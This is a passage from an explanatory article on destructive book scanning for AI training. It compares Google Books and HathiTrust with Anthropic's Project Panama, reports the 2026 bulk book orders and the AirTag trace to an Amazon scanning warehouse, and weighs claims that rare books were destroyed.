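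The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided a related but easier case in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* (2014). A group of universities had founded HathiTrust, a non-profit, in 2008 to pool the digital copies they had received from Google. By the time of the ruling, it had 80 member institutions and more than ten million works. Its public search gave only page numbers and the number of times a word appeared, and showed no text from books in copyright unless the owner agreed. The court called this "a quintessentially transformative use".

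HathiTrust also gave full-text access to readers who were blind or could not hold a book or turn its pages. The court held that this was fair use but not transformative, since these readers were using the books for the purpose the authors had intended. When the same court later ruled against the Internet Archive, it again held that changing a book's format is not transformative in itself.

The universities had strict security. Only nine people had keys to the server racks, and software blocked anyone who read pages at machine speed. HathiTrust kept four copies of every book, two on servers and two on backup tapes. Leval's court found all four reasonable, so it did not require one copy to replace another, whereas Anthropic's scans replaced the printed books.

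The libraries also wanted to print replacements for lost or damaged books that they could no longer buy at a fair price. The judges sent that question back to the lower court because nothing showed that the authors who were suing held the copyright to any such book. *HathiTrust* is therefore weaker support for preservation copying than people sometimes assume.

### The two projects side by side

| | Google's library scanning | Project Panama |
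|---|---|---|
| Source of the books | Partner libraries lent them | Anthropic bought them, often second-hand |
| Payment | Nothing to authors for the scans | The price of each book to the seller, with royalties only on new copies |
| Fate of the paper | Returned to the library | Recycled |
| Who can use the scans | The public can search them and see snippets, and libraries hold copies of their own books | Anthropic's staff |
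| Security | Computers cut off from the public internet, and contracts that bind the libraries | No sign of leaks to outsiders, but few internal limits |
| Purpose | To help people find books and study language | To train language models and keep a permanent research library |
| Legal ground for scanning | Search and snippets inform the public without replacing the book | Each scan replaces a bought copy and stays inside the company |

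### How Alsup used Google Books for and against Anthropic

Judge Alsup relied on the Google decision in his fair use order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For the bought books, he cited it to show that digitising a book to reveal information about it can be transformative. He compared Anthropic's filters on Claude with Google's limits on snippets, which had kept the search tool "from devolving into a reading tool". He also took from Leval's opinion the point that the amount of text reaching the public matters more than the amount copied.

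The comparison with snippets supports the ruling on training fairly well, as long as the filters work, but it gives less support to the ruling on scanning. Google's search let the public find which books contained a word, and Leval stressed that this added to public knowledge. Anthropic's search helped its own engineers find training material. Alsup treated searchability as valuable no matter who benefits, which extends the Google decision beyond its facts.

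Judge Alsup also used the Google Books case against Anthropic over the pirated books. Google had started with authorised copies that libraries already owned, and had used each scan directly for a purpose that was itself fair use. He found that Anthropic's pirated files met neither condition.

Anthropic answered that it could, in theory, have borrowed books from a library, as Google did, or bought used ones, without paying the authors in either case. Alsup replied that Anthropic had instead taken the books from pirate sites.

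### What the public got

Google's project gave the public a free index to millions of books, most of them non-fiction and out of print. A local historian can search for a family name and find it in a book she would not have thought to open. Researchers can also use Google's Ngram tool to chart how often phrases appear over the centuries and trace changes such as the shift from "the United States are" to "the United States is".

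The libraries' copies of the scans may prove to be the more lasting benefit. If Google closed its book search, the libraries would still have both the scans and the printed books. The copies also gave disabled readers potential access to ten million volumes through HathiTrust, whereas blind readers could previously borrow only a few hundred thousand titles. They became a public source of training data as well, when Harvard released old books from its work with Google to AI researchers.

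The public got much less than Google had once hoped to provide. Readers can still see only snippets of most books in copyright. Fortune (2017) quoted Somers on how strange it was that Google held 25 million books "and nobody is allowed to read them". The failed settlement would have made many of them available, but it would also have given one company unusual power over out-of-print books.

The public cannot search Anthropic's scans as it can Google's, so any public benefit comes through Claude. That benefit could be large, because Claude answers questions, drafts letters and fixes code for people who would never search a library index, many of whom use it for free. If the scanned books made Claude a better writer, all of its users gain a little.

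But a model is a poor substitute for an index. Someone who asks Claude when Roosevelt caught polio will probably get the right year. Google's search also identifies the biography and the page, so the reader can check the claim and find the rest of the story. Training Claude doesn't normally record which book a fact came from, and the public can't search the scans used to train it.

Alsup's ruling also gives Anthropic a reason to keep the scans private, since he relied on the company not sharing them. Giving a university the scan of *The Feather Thief* would weaken Anthropic's defence. Google could give scans to its partner libraries because each library already owned the book. Anthropic could still publish in full any books that are out of copyright.

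### The Internet Archive's scanning

The Internet Archive, a non-profit much smaller than Google, scans books without destroying them. Its operators use a machine called the Scribe, which holds the book in a V-shaped cradle while they turn the pages by hand. In *Mass Digitization of Books*, the librarian Karen Coyle reported that, by the Archive's own figures, scanning cost about 10 cents a page and took 30 to 60 minutes a book. At that price, a 300-page book would cost about $30 to scan.

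The Archive used the Scribe for the Open Content Alliance, a group that set out to be more open than Google about its methods and to scan only public-domain books. The alliance was scanning about ten thousand books a month, and Anthropic's proposal called for at least eight times as many.

At the Library of Congress, the Archive's staff also scanned brittle books printed before 1923. Each worker produced 500 images an hour, and the books were free to read online within 72 hours, according to Gail Fineberg. The staff scanned these books because the paper was old, but did so without cutting them apart.

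At the Archive's price, scanning two million books would have cost Anthropic $60 million before it had bought any.

### Newspapers, microfilm and Double Fold

Libraries have also destroyed printed originals after copying them. From the mid-twentieth century, the Library of Congress and many other American libraries replaced bound newspapers with microfilm, which stores tiny photographs of the pages on reels. Workers often cut the volumes apart so the pages would lie flat under the camera, and libraries then sold or threw away the paper. Microfilm saved much shelf space, and librarians feared that the acidic newsprint would crumble anyway.

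The novelist Nicholson Baker attacked this policy in *Double Fold* (2001). The title refers to a test in which a librarian folds the corner of a page back and forth until it breaks. Baker argued that the test is a poor way to tell whether someone can read a book, since readers turn pages rather than fold them. He thought librarians had exaggerated the danger to old paper. He also complained that the film was often blurred or had pages missing, and that black-and-white film lost the colour of illustrated supplements and comics.

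Baker had already set up a charity to buy long runs of American newspapers that the British Library was selling, and Duke University later took the collection. In the book, he called for federally funded copying programmes to use only non-destructive methods and to keep the originals.

Many librarians thought he had been unfair. Richard Cox, who taught archival studies at the University of Pittsburgh, replied in *Vandals in the Stacks?* (2002) that no library can keep everything and that choosing what to save is part of the job. Money spent on storing every newspaper can't go to other collections. Film also let readers in many cities use a paper that had been kept in one building. But in *The Evidence in Hand* (2001), the Council on Library and Information Resources, an American research group, recognized the value of originals and recommended shared repositories to preserve them.

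Baker's complaint about bad copies also applies to Anthropic, which threw the originals away too. His complaint about lost originals is weaker for a mass-market paperback than for a newspaper with only a few complete runs left. However, the librarians' best defence was that microfilm gave more people access to the text, which Anthropic's scans do not.

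## Other buyers and the effect on the used-book trade

During 2026, used booksellers on several continents received large anonymous orders for books that had often sat unsold for years. Many sellers suspected AI companies, and some suspected Anthropic in particular. Reporters and booksellers have traced only a few shipments. The best-documented one went to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas where workers cut up and scan books. Most of the other buyers remain unidentified.

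### What booksellers saw

Early in 2026, James Payne, a rare-book dealer in Brooklyn, saw a surge in orders for titles that even he found obscure, such as *Home Long-Term Oxygen Treatment in Italy*. By August his revenue had roughly doubled from a year earlier, according to the Wall Street Journal article *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*. Sellers elsewhere described buyers with names like Red Sparrow Project and Blue Finch Project, who ordered dozens or hundreds of books at once on unrelated subjects and did not haggle. Some shops had to work out how to ship 200 books in one order when they had never packed more than 20.

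Jessica DuPont, who runs Half Moon Used Books in New York State, used to get one or two orders a month through Alibris, an online marketplace for second-hand books. In March 2026, according to Hell Gate's *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* (2026), buyers including Green Parrot Project and "Scan PB" began sending her as many as 60 orders a day, mostly for academic books. She raised her prices by 10 per cent and they kept buying.

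The orders stopped after two months. DuPont had made about $38,000 after Alibris took its 20 per cent commission, so the buyers had paid about $47,500. That would be about $13 an order if she had received 60 orders every day, but 60 was the peak, so the real average was higher.

In Britain, Stuart Manley of Barter Books in Northumberland told the BBC that he had seen nothing like the bulk buying in 30 years. The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book* reports that one bulk purchase matched a normal week's sales. Kennys, a bookshop in Galway, told the Irish Times about an order for 5,000 books that included decades-old driving manuals. Canadian sellers were also receiving mysterious bulk orders by 1 September, Maimann (2026) reported in *Used bookstores navigate ‘suspicious’ bulk orders amid AI book-shredding fears*.

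That summer Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem, received an email from a woman who said she worked for a company called 2077AI. She asked for the prices of 3,001 titles and the cost of shipping them to China. De Vries and several other Dutch dealers who received the same message took it for spam, and no sale followed. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* (Sataua, 2026) found that most of the titles were academic books from 2020 and 2021. These predate ChatGPT, so they would suit a developer looking for recent text that no AI had written. But the email did not mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions.

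### The companies in between

A bookseller who fills one of these orders usually doesn't learn who wants the books. Maiberg (2026) explains in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* that online marketplaces keep the buyers anonymous. The seller sends the books to the marketplace's warehouse, where staff sort and forward them. DuPont said her buyers also disguised their bulk purchases as orders from separate individuals, which wasted a lot of packaging.

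The secrecy may help to hold prices down, since DuPont raised hers once she saw that her buyers would pay.

The reports name several companies that may have handled books or requests for them:

| Company | Its part in the reports | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| Alibris | Marketplace through which DuPont received her orders | Told her they came from a new client and that it did not know where the books ended up |
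| Biblio | Marketplace that handled the order with the hidden tracker | Did not reply to 404 Media |
| Trifinity | Shipping company whose Wisconsin warehouse held the tracked book for about two weeks | None reported |
| Zoom Books | Canadian company linked by German and Swiss media to unusual bulk orders | Told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the purchases were part of its normal recycling and trading |
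| 2077AI | Sender of the Dutch request | Did not reply to Fortune |

None of these companies has confirmed in these reports that it supplies an AI developer. Alibris's answer suggests that even a marketplace may know only the next company in the supply chain.

ISBNdb, which sells data about books, attracted the most attention because it openly advertised to AI developers. Its website offered to source between 1,000 and a million printed books for "LLM training needs". Its blog discussed how Anthropic had destroyed books and warned that "'AI company destroys two million books' is not a headline that generates sympathy."

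On 21 July 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported on these pages, and ISBNdb then removed them. ISBNdb said that it had "never purchased, scanned, or sold a book" and that the offer was a test of market interest, according to Snopes' *Are AI companies scanning and destroying millions of books, including rare titles?*. ISBNdb also told Fortune that it had never launched the service. Nobody has published evidence of a customer or a shipment. The advertisement shows only that a company familiar with the book trade thought AI developers might pay for such a service. Hell Gate is therefore probably wrong to list ISBNdb with Alibris and Biblio as a platform on which orders rose.

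### The tracker that led to Amazon

In July 2026 a bookseller told Emanuel Maiberg, a co-founder of 404 Media, about an order placed on Biblio for around 1,000 books. The seller agreed to hide an Apple AirTag in one of the books, on condition that 404 Media did not name the seller.

The book flew from a California airport to Milwaukee and went to Trifinity's warehouse near Kenosha, Wisconsin. About two weeks later it began moving west, apparently by truck. It spent a night at a truck stop in Grand Junction, Colorado, and reached Amazon's LAS8 warehouse in Las Vegas the next day.

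This puzzled Maiberg at first, because LAS8 mostly prints books to order. But the AirTag was at the north end of the building, where Amazon runs a separate operation called VGT3, whose logo is a dinosaur holding a book. On a forum for Amazon workers, employees had described receiving large shipments of books there, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. One wrote, "All we do is scan books."

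Amazon did not deny any of this. It said only that it buys books commercially to improve "the products and services our customers use", which could mean AI training or something else.

An AirTag reports its position through nearby iPhones. It shows where a book went, but not who paid for it or what happened to it inside a building. The evidence that VGT3 destroys books comes from its workers. Amazon may have placed the Biblio order itself or bought the books from a supplier that had. The tracker also provides no information about the thousands of other bulk orders that sellers received.

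A bookseller in the Pacific Northwest had independently run a similar test. In late June and early July, she hid trackers inside the back covers of books in two shipments. One book went from Kenosha to northern Las Vegas, near at least two Amazon buildings, and then to Mexicali, Mexico. She could not get an exact address there, but Dow Jones reports that the map shows a large recycled-paper plant at that location. Amazon's tracked purchase was therefore probably not an isolated shipment, and the paper is probably recycled in Mexico.

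Her other book went through an Alibris warehouse in Ohio to an industrial complex in Addison, Illinois. The address matched that of a company with a large book-scanning business. "I think that's where it died," she said. So books probably reached scanners by at least two routes, only one of which led to Amazon.

That Amazon uses the scans for AI is still an inference, though a strong one. GeekWire's *How an AirTag planted by a reporter* (2026) considers other explanations. Amazon has digitised books for two decades, for example to let shoppers search inside them, but publishers supply the files for that service. A VGT3 employee told 404 Media that staff had first heard the scans were for Kindle e-books. The employee doubted this because of copyright, and Amazon would indeed need permission to sell most of these books digitally. Buying obscure printed books in bulk makes much more sense if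 Amazon wants their text as training data.

### Inside the warehouse

The same employee described the work in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (2026). Workers unpack the books into plastic bins and send them to a receiving area, where others scan the barcodes to check whether Amazon needs each book. At the next stations, one person at a time slides a book into a machine with a safety cover and presses a button to lower the blade. The loose pages travel on carts, with pieces of cardboard apparently separating the books. After scanning, workers throw the pages together into boxes, so nobody could reassemble a book.

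The employee counted 20 to 25 scanners and compared them to machines that count cash. If they run for half of each eight-hour day at the 300 images a minute that Ricoh claims for its fi-8950, they could scan about a million 300-page books in six months. That is within the range Anthropic planned in its scanning proposal. VGT3 may well have scanned fewer because, according to The Next Web, workers wrote on the forum that it ran short of books earlier in 2026 and at one point ran out.

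Used bookshops were only one source. The employee saw brand-new books, pallets of Japanese books, many German and Russian titles, and stock that seemed to come from libraries, including a lot from the University of London. A library may have sold its discards to a dealer without knowing where they would go, so these books don't show that any library dealt with Amazon directly.

Staff threw duplicates and other unwanted books into boxes six or seven feet tall. Managers reportedly said these would go back to the vendors, but the employee doubted it because of how staff handled them. If Amazon discards these books too, it destroys more books than it scans.

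The barcodes may help explain why the orders looked so random. FlowingData quotes a passage in which Maiberg links them to a theory among booksellers that AI companies are working through the list of ISBNs. One seller had noticed that very large orders never included rare books without ISBNs. A buyer with such a list would want a medical monograph as much as a cookbook if it had neither. The mixture of titles and the preference for books with ISBNs support this theory better than the barcode scanning does. The scanning is weak evidence because any warehouse that handles millions of books would log them the same way.

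### Which buyers can be identified

The evidence of Anthropic's book buying comes mainly from its own 2024 documents. According to Snopes, an internal memo from October of that year shows that the company had already bought millions of books. Snopes also reproduces the Project Panama planning memo, dated 13 April 2024. In July 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic purchases books through regular commercial markets, which suggests that it was still buying.

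No published document or tracker connects Anthropic to any of the anonymous orders of 2026. Tom Turvey, who ran its purchasing, was exchanging emails with the dealer Wonder Book in August 2024. Wonder Book's owner, Chuck Roberts, later wrote on his blog about "The Book Rush of ’26" and wondered whether he would move a million books. Anthropic could be one of his customers, but emails from two years earlier don't establish that. DuPont's orders are equally hard to attribute. Hell Gate tells her story alongside Project Panama, but she learned from Alibris only that it had a new client.

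One tracked shipment and workers' accounts show that Amazon obtains printed books in bulk and cuts them up. The forum post about scanning books dates from around August 2025, so Amazon's VGT3 site was running within about two months of Judge Alsup's fair use ruling. Amazon may have planned the site before the ruling, since equipping and staffing it would take time. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but none of the reporting suggests that VGT3 scans books for Anthropic.

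The evidence about **SpaceX**, which owns the AI developer xAI, is a post on X by its chief executive, Elon Musk, during the summer's protests. He wrote that he had asked the company's AI staff to keep rare books in a library and to "scan them the hard way" instead of cutting off the spines. This implies that the team scans printed books or plans to, and that cutting is its usual method. Musk didn't say in the post how many books the company had bought or whether it had already destroyed any rare ones. SpaceX did not answer the Journal's request for more detail.

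Most of the remaining orders have no known buyer. Red Sparrow, Blue Finch and Green Parrot could be three customers or one customer using three names. The scanning company in Illinois could be working for any developer, or for a business that supplies several of them.

### Prices and stock

Small shops probably felt this demand late because buyers started with the big dealers. Scott Brown, who owns Downtown Brown Books in Portland, Oregon, writes in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* that from the second half of 2025 AI companies wanted more books than sellers like Better World Books and Thrift Books could supply. He believes he has sold four books to AI companies, for a total of $439. One was a $150 first edition of the children's book *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*, the cheapest copy on the marketplace AbeBooks.

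These prices are far above the rough estimate of $10 to $20 for Anthropic to buy and scan a book. Four books are a tiny sample, but the difference makes sense because a developer that has already bought the common titles has to pay more for each one it still lacks.

The fair use ruling may also increase the number of copies destroyed, because a second developer that wants the same protection as Anthropic has to buy and cut up its own copy. A supplier could save books by scanning one copy and selling the file to five developers, but it could no longer argue that each scan merely replaces a printed book.

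Purchases by several AI companies could quickly raise the price of an obscure title. Suppose five copies are for sale, at $20, $30, $45, $80 and $150. If three AI companies each buy the cheapest one left, the next reader has to pay $80. The same purchases would make no visible difference to the price of a bestseller. "The world no longer needs five million copies of *The Da Vinci Code*," Manley told the BBC. The public evidence on prices comes from individual sellers' accounts, which can't show how much the market as a whole has changed.

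Many dealers welcomed the immediate effect. One told Brown that 80 per cent of the books sold to bulk buyers had been listed online for 15 or 20 years and would almost certainly have ended up in a dumpster or a donation box. A South African seller said much the same about Afrikaans poetry and local histories. Mike Floreani, a Texas divorce lawyer who sells books online, told the Journal that he had broken his sales record three months running by selling what he calls dead stock. DuPont said the money let her keep two assistants after a bad year.

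One dealer who cancelled several orders took "a massive hit" to the rating that a marketplace gives sellers for filling orders. Others hold back only the copies they consider special. When a buyer with "SCAN" in its shipping name ordered a $90 inscribed copy of a Ray Bradbury book from Brown, he asked another dealer to send an unsigned copy instead.

The longer-term effect on the trade is less clear, since a dealer can sell 20 years of unsold stock only once. Allan Stypeck's Second Story Books, near Washington, has 75,000 books online and was negotiating in August to sell directly to one of the bulk buyers. A direct sale would avoid the marketplace's commission and might reveal who the customer was. But Stypeck fears that the purpose of these purchases will threaten the survival of his business. Brown worries that AI may replace the professionals who buy most of his books.

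### Whether the buying continues

The orders have come in waves. DuPont's orders stopped after about two months, while Floreani was still setting records in August. On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that booksellers in several countries were receiving mass orders, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026). Its main example was DuPont, whose surge had begun in the spring. The report is therefore better evidence that demand has lasted than that it is still growing.

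Brown expects the rush to end fairly soon, once the large AI companies have everything they need. It is plausible that any one company will stop buying, because it needs only one copy of each book. But a developer that starts later will have to build its own collection, and some of the cheapest copies will be gone by then.

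## Whether rare books were destroyed

Anthropic deliberately bought uncommon books, but nobody has named a rare book that it destroyed or shown that it cut up the last surviving copy of a book. It may have done either, because it bought millions of volumes and has not published a list of them. In its denial, the company also uses "rare" more narrowly than many of its critics do.

### What counts as a rare book

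People arguing about Project Panama often use one of these terms where another would be accurate:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Somebody has owned it before | A second-hand copy of *The Da Vinci Code* |
| Out of print | The publisher no longer sells it | A 1991 manual for the WordPerfect word processor |
| Uncommon or scarce | Few copies are for sale at any one time | An academic monograph with a small print run |
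| Rare | Hard to find, and collectors or libraries want it | The 1937 first edition of *The Hobbit* |
| Antiquarian | Old and collectable, with no fixed cut-off date | An eighteenth-century pamphlet |
| Last surviving copy | No other copy exists anywhere | The 1594 edition of *Titus Andronicus* at the Folger Library in Washington |

In the book trade, a rare book has to be wanted as well as scarce. John Carter's *ABC for Book Collectors*, the trade's standard glossary, quotes the historian Paul Angle's definition of a rare book as "important, desirable and hard to get". A soil-mechanics manual that survives in three copies is not rare in this sense if nobody collects such manuals.

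Librarians also consider importance and give more weight to age. The American Library Association's rare books section lists kinds of early printing that buyers generally seek, including anything printed before 1501 and books printed in the Americas before 1801. Many libraries treat everything printed before about 1830 as special, because printers still worked by hand.

Out-of-print books are far more common than rare books, but readers often depend on dealers for them. The National Library of Australia's *How to find out of print books* advises readers to start with a second-hand or antiquarian bookseller. If an AI company buys the only copy on the market, readers can't buy the book, even if 50 libraries still have it.

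The Oregon bookseller Scott Brown checked how rare the four books he believes he sold to AI companies were. He wrote in a comment on his Downtown Brown newsletter that one was still in print, another was a somewhat scarce collectable, and the other two were the only copies for sale anywhere. Brown still expects libraries to preserve almost all the books that AI companies cut up, but he worries that several companies buying at once could use up the market supply of tens of thousands of scarce titles.

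### The "less common" email

The best evidence that Anthropic wanted scarce books is an email exchange with the dealer Wonder Book that began on 27 August 2024. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, Tom Turvey, who ran the buying, confirmed in the exchange that "less common books are a great place to start." The dealer seems to have proposed the idea, since Snopes says Turvey "confirmed" it. Turvey did not define "less common".

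Turvey probably meant books that Anthropic did not already have. The company wanted only one copy of each title, and by October it had bought millions of books, so a dealer's most common stock would largely have been duplicates. To a bulk seller, "less common" might mean any book that wasn't a bestseller. Turvey was telling one dealer what he wanted first, and the email doesn't show what Wonder Book sent or how old the books were.

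Snopes also examined a 211-page document that explains how to categorise books. The document links, as an example, to the category "Antiques and Collectibles" on the website of the Book Industry Study Group, an American trade body. Snopes could not tell whether this meant antique books or books about antiques. Books about antiques are much more likely, because the group's categories describe subjects, and this one covers guides to things like old furniture and coins. It is also an obvious example to choose because it comes first in the alphabetical list.

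An article carried by beSpacific in June 2025 noted that the court documents did not indicate that Anthropic had destroyed any rare books. The exhibits unsealed in 2026 include a stated preference for less common books.

Snopes gave a rating of "mostly true" to the claim that AI companies were destroying millions of books, including rare ones, but listed the meaning of "less common" as undetermined. Media Bias Fact Check's *Are AI companies scanning and destroying millions of books, including uncommon titles?*, an entry in a directory of fact-checks, gives the same rating. The evidence fits that title's word, "uncommon", better than "rare".

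### What Anthropic denied

A spokesperson told Snopes that "none of our data acquisition programs buy and destroy 'rare' or 'antiquarian' books". The company made much the same statement to the Guardian, Fortune and the BBC.

Snopes (2026) wrote in a newsletter about its reporting that a reader had pointed out that its fact-check seemed to contradict what Anthropic told the Guardian. Snopes asked the company to define "rare" and at first received the same statement again. When Snopes insisted, the spokesperson distinguished "rare and valuable" books, meaning something like collectables, from books that are merely harder to find, including professional and reference books in the humanities, social sciences, science and engineering. Snopes concluded that this distinction could leave Anthropic free to buy many rare books that are not collectors' items, and it kept its rating.

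Anthropic's distinction is close to the one the book trade uses, so the denial may well be true. But it does not cover the books whose last copies are easiest to lose. Collectors look after valuable first editions, but an unwanted conference report may survive only because a dealer never threw it out.

The statement also doesn't explain how the company would keep a rare book out of a batch of tens of thousands. Price probably kept out books that dealers knew were valuable, because Anthropic had a limit on what it would pay for a book, and a dealer who knows that a pamphlet is worth $2,000 will not include it in a bulk sale at a few dollars a volume. A rare book could still have been included if the dealer hadn't noticed its value.

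### Where the claims about last copies come from

The most alarming reports rarely name a specific book. TechRadar's *A cultural crime against humanity?* says in its headline that AI firms are destroying "ultra-rare books", but the article is about demand for printed books published before 2022, which include nearly every book ever printed.

Other sources describe the destruction of rare books as a possibility. Advocacy groups wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission in August that digital firms might buy the last copies of some rare books, according to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026). Inquisitr reported that Derek Walker, who owns the Edinburgh bookshop McNaughtan's, said the loss would be substantial if somebody bought a sole surviving eighteenth-century edition to destroy it, though he was not describing a sale he had made.

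One bookseller told 404 Media, "I don't like that uncommon books are being pulped" (Midlane, 2026, *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them*). The bookseller said "uncommon" rather than "rare", and the remark does not identify the buyer.

Two entries in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, say that rare or irreplaceable books were destroyed, but both summarise news coverage and provide no independent evidence of this. *Anthropic's Destructive Book Digitization for AI Training* (OECD, 2026) states that Anthropic destroyed "rare works", and *AI Companies Destroy Rare Books for Model Training* (OECD, 2026) refers to the loss of "irreplaceable cultural artifacts". Both entries carry the label "AI generated" and a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views.

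SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), an essay on an independent blog, found "almost no verifiable sourcing" behind the story that the last copies of eighteenth-century texts were destroyed. The essay is just as critical of the documented destruction, and argues that the exaggerated story makes it easier to dismiss.

### What an ISBN shows about a book's age

British publishers began numbering their books in 1967, and the international ISBN followed in 1970. A buyer who orders only by ISBN will therefore receive almost nothing printed before the late 1960s. The text may be much older. A modern paperback of *Gulliver's Travels* has an ISBN, for example, but cutting it up does not harm an eighteenth-century edition.

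A recent book is also more likely to be preserved in a library, because many countries require publishers to give copies of new books to national libraries, a rule known as legal deposit. The British Library is entitled to one copy of every book published in the United Kingdom. But small publishers sometimes ignore the rule, and a village history society that printed 200 copies of a book may never have applied for an ISBN either.

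The 2026 bulk orders fit this pattern fairly well, since one seller's largest orders left out rare books without ISBNs. In Rhiannon Piper's *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books*, an essay from a conservator's point of view, the Houston bookseller Charlie Becker describes his large orders as overwhelmingly ordinary non-fiction from the 1970s to the 1990s, including an outdated travel guide to Denver.

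There may be exceptions. *Has anyone ever heard of Zoom Books?*, a forum thread, quotes a translated press report about purchases by Zoom Books, the Canadian company linked to unusual orders in Europe. The books included a 1970s publication about the human-tower builders of Granollers, near Barcelona, and dietary recommendations from the Spanish Civil War. If the dietary recommendations were a 1930s original, they had no ISBN. Zoom Books denies digitising or destroying books, and nobody has shown that these went to an AI company.

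None of this settles what Anthropic bought in 2024, because no public document says that it refused books without ISBNs.

### How to check for lost last copies

Researchers could test the claim with a union catalogue, which combines the records of many libraries. The largest is OCLC's WorldCat; OCLC is a library cooperative. For each title in a bulk order, they would find the right edition and count the libraries that report a printed copy. They would have to exclude e-books and combine duplicate records for the same edition.

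The Law Society of Ireland's *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* mentions some subjects from Irish bulk orders that would make good test cases. One is marriage litigation in medieval England, which is also the title of a book by the legal historian R. H. Helmholz. If the order was for this book, a researcher would count library copies of the 1974 Cambridge University Press edition and ignore later reprints. The count should run into the hundreds, because university libraries around the world buy Cambridge's academic books. Losing one dealer's copy would make no practical difference to the book's survival.

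The Granollers publication might give a very different result. If WorldCat listed no copies, the researcher would next search the catalogues of Catalan libraries and local archives, since many small collections do not report to WorldCat. Even if those catalogues listed none, private owners might still have copies. The count can also be too high, because some libraries forget to remove a record after discarding the book.

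A dealer's copy matters more when libraries hold fewer copies. Suppose each copy has a 20 per cent chance of being lost over the next 50 years, independently of the others.

| Library copies | Chance that every copy is lost if the dealer's copy survives the sale | Chance if the buyer destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.006% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 4% | 20% |
| 0 | 20% | 100% |

The 20 per cent figure is invented, and a dealer's copy is probably less safe than a library's. But the table shows that the total number of books destroyed is a poor measure of the harm, because nearly all of the risk comes from titles with few or no library copies.

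A small sample would not rule out titles that no library holds. If a researcher checked 300 random titles from a list of two million and found library copies of every one, as many as 1 per cent of the list, or 20,000 titles, could still have none (0.99^300 is about 5 per cent, the usual threshold for this kind of test). Matching the whole list against library catalogues with software would be better.

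Outsiders can't do this for Anthropic, because its catalogue and the exact number of books it bought are still secret. The 2077AI list that Sataua examined can't replace that catalogue, because it has no known connection to Anthropic and would reveal little about older used books.

Anthropic could do the check itself. Its buyers' database of wanted books held "complete metadata", according to the class certification order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Comparing those records with library catalogues would have identified many of the scarcest titles before anyone cut them. The company could also let a national library make the comparison in confidence, which would test its denial without revealing to competitors what it owns.

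### Why an ordinary copy might be worth keeping

Two copies of the same title can contain different texts. In the 1937 edition of *The Hobbit*, Gollum is willing to give up his magic ring as a prize. J. R. R. Tolkien rewrote the chapter for the 1951 edition to suit *The Lord of the Rings*. A buyer who wants one copy of each title might accept either edition, and software that removes duplicates could treat them as the same book because most of the words match.

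A copy can also show who owned it and how they used it. SmarterArticles lists bookplates, signatures, library stamps and booksellers' pencilled codes as evidence. In *The End of Books*, an essay in The Yale Review, Sheila Liming describes studying the surviving half of the novelist Edith Wharton's library to learn how she used it. The other half burned in London during the Blitz. Owners' marks are most valuable when the owner is famous or the book is part of a known collection, so this argument applies to few paperbacks in a bulk order.

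Books in languages with few speakers and books about small places are at greater risk. They usually had short print runs, and fewer libraries collect them. That scarcity also makes them attractive to a developer that already owns the common titles.

Piper argues more broadly that books can be important without being rare. Losing one old WordPerfect manual matters little, but millions of such books together show what ordinary people bought and read in a given decade. She also points out that most countries' laws treat a mass-market paperback and the last copy of a book alike. Her argument is strongest if the buying continues for years without anyone counting the remaining copies, and much weaker when applied to any single company that takes one copy of each title.

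The librarian Hana Lee Goldin is most concerned about secrecy. She argues that people could recognise earlier destruction of books when it happened, but that outsiders can't prove this kind of loss or trace it to anyone. If a book survives only as a private scan, a reader who doubts an AI model's account of it can't check the source.

### Libraries and publishers destroy books too

Jacob Bruggeman, who resold used books for years, replies that libraries and booksellers discard books all the time. Librarians call this weeding and do it to make room for books that people will borrow. Bruggeman quotes Matthew Battles, who wrote two decades ago, while a Harvard librarian, that major libraries were selling, pulping or storing books "by the millions of volumes". He also cites Nicholson Baker's account of the San Francisco Public Library, which sent a few hundred thousand books to landfill after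 its new building turned out to be too small.

Liming saw the same thing on a smaller scale in 2018, when a construction loader poured thousands of books into a dumpster behind her university's library, which wanted the space for lounges. She describes the scene at the start of her essay, which RealClearBooks (2026) reprinted.

The book trade discards books too. Bruggeman used to bring home 500 to 600 books at a time from library and estate sales, and 60 to 70 per cent of them were not worth listing online. Publishers also pulp unsold copies. In 2003 the BBC reported that builders had used about 2.5 million pulped Mills & Boon romances in the surface of England's M6 Toll motorway. That is more than the two million books at the upper end of Anthropic's scanning plan.

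Huxiu's *“AI焚书”，其实是个误解* ("'AI Book Burning' Is Actually a Misunderstanding", 2026) compares Anthropic's purchases with the size of the used-book market. The British dealer World of Books alone sold 31 million books in 2024. At that rate, it would sell two million in about three and a half weeks.

These figures show that Anthropic's project did not threaten the general supply of used books, but they are weaker evidence that scarce titles were safe. A publisher that pulps a million unsold romances destroys many copies of each title, but plenty of others survive. A developer that buys and destroys one copy each of two million titles reaches many more titles that have hardly any copies left.

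Librarians also usually know what they are discarding, and research libraries often check whether others hold a book before getting rid of it. When the National Library of New Zealand set out to dispose of about 600,000 foreign books, it published lists of the titles. Critics still objected strongly, but the lists let them argue about particular books. The San Francisco case shows that libraries are not always this careful.

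Bruggeman also cites a New Yorker essay by Francesca Mancino, which he reads as finding little substance in the complaints. He relies partly on the fair use ruling, which did not deal with preservation. Mancino interviewed Melanie Walsh, who teaches at the University of Washington's Information School. Walsh suggested that obscure academic books might have more influence as part of Claude than they would otherwise. That is plausible for a monograph nobody has opened in 20 years, though Claude's users would rarely know that the book had contributed to an answer.

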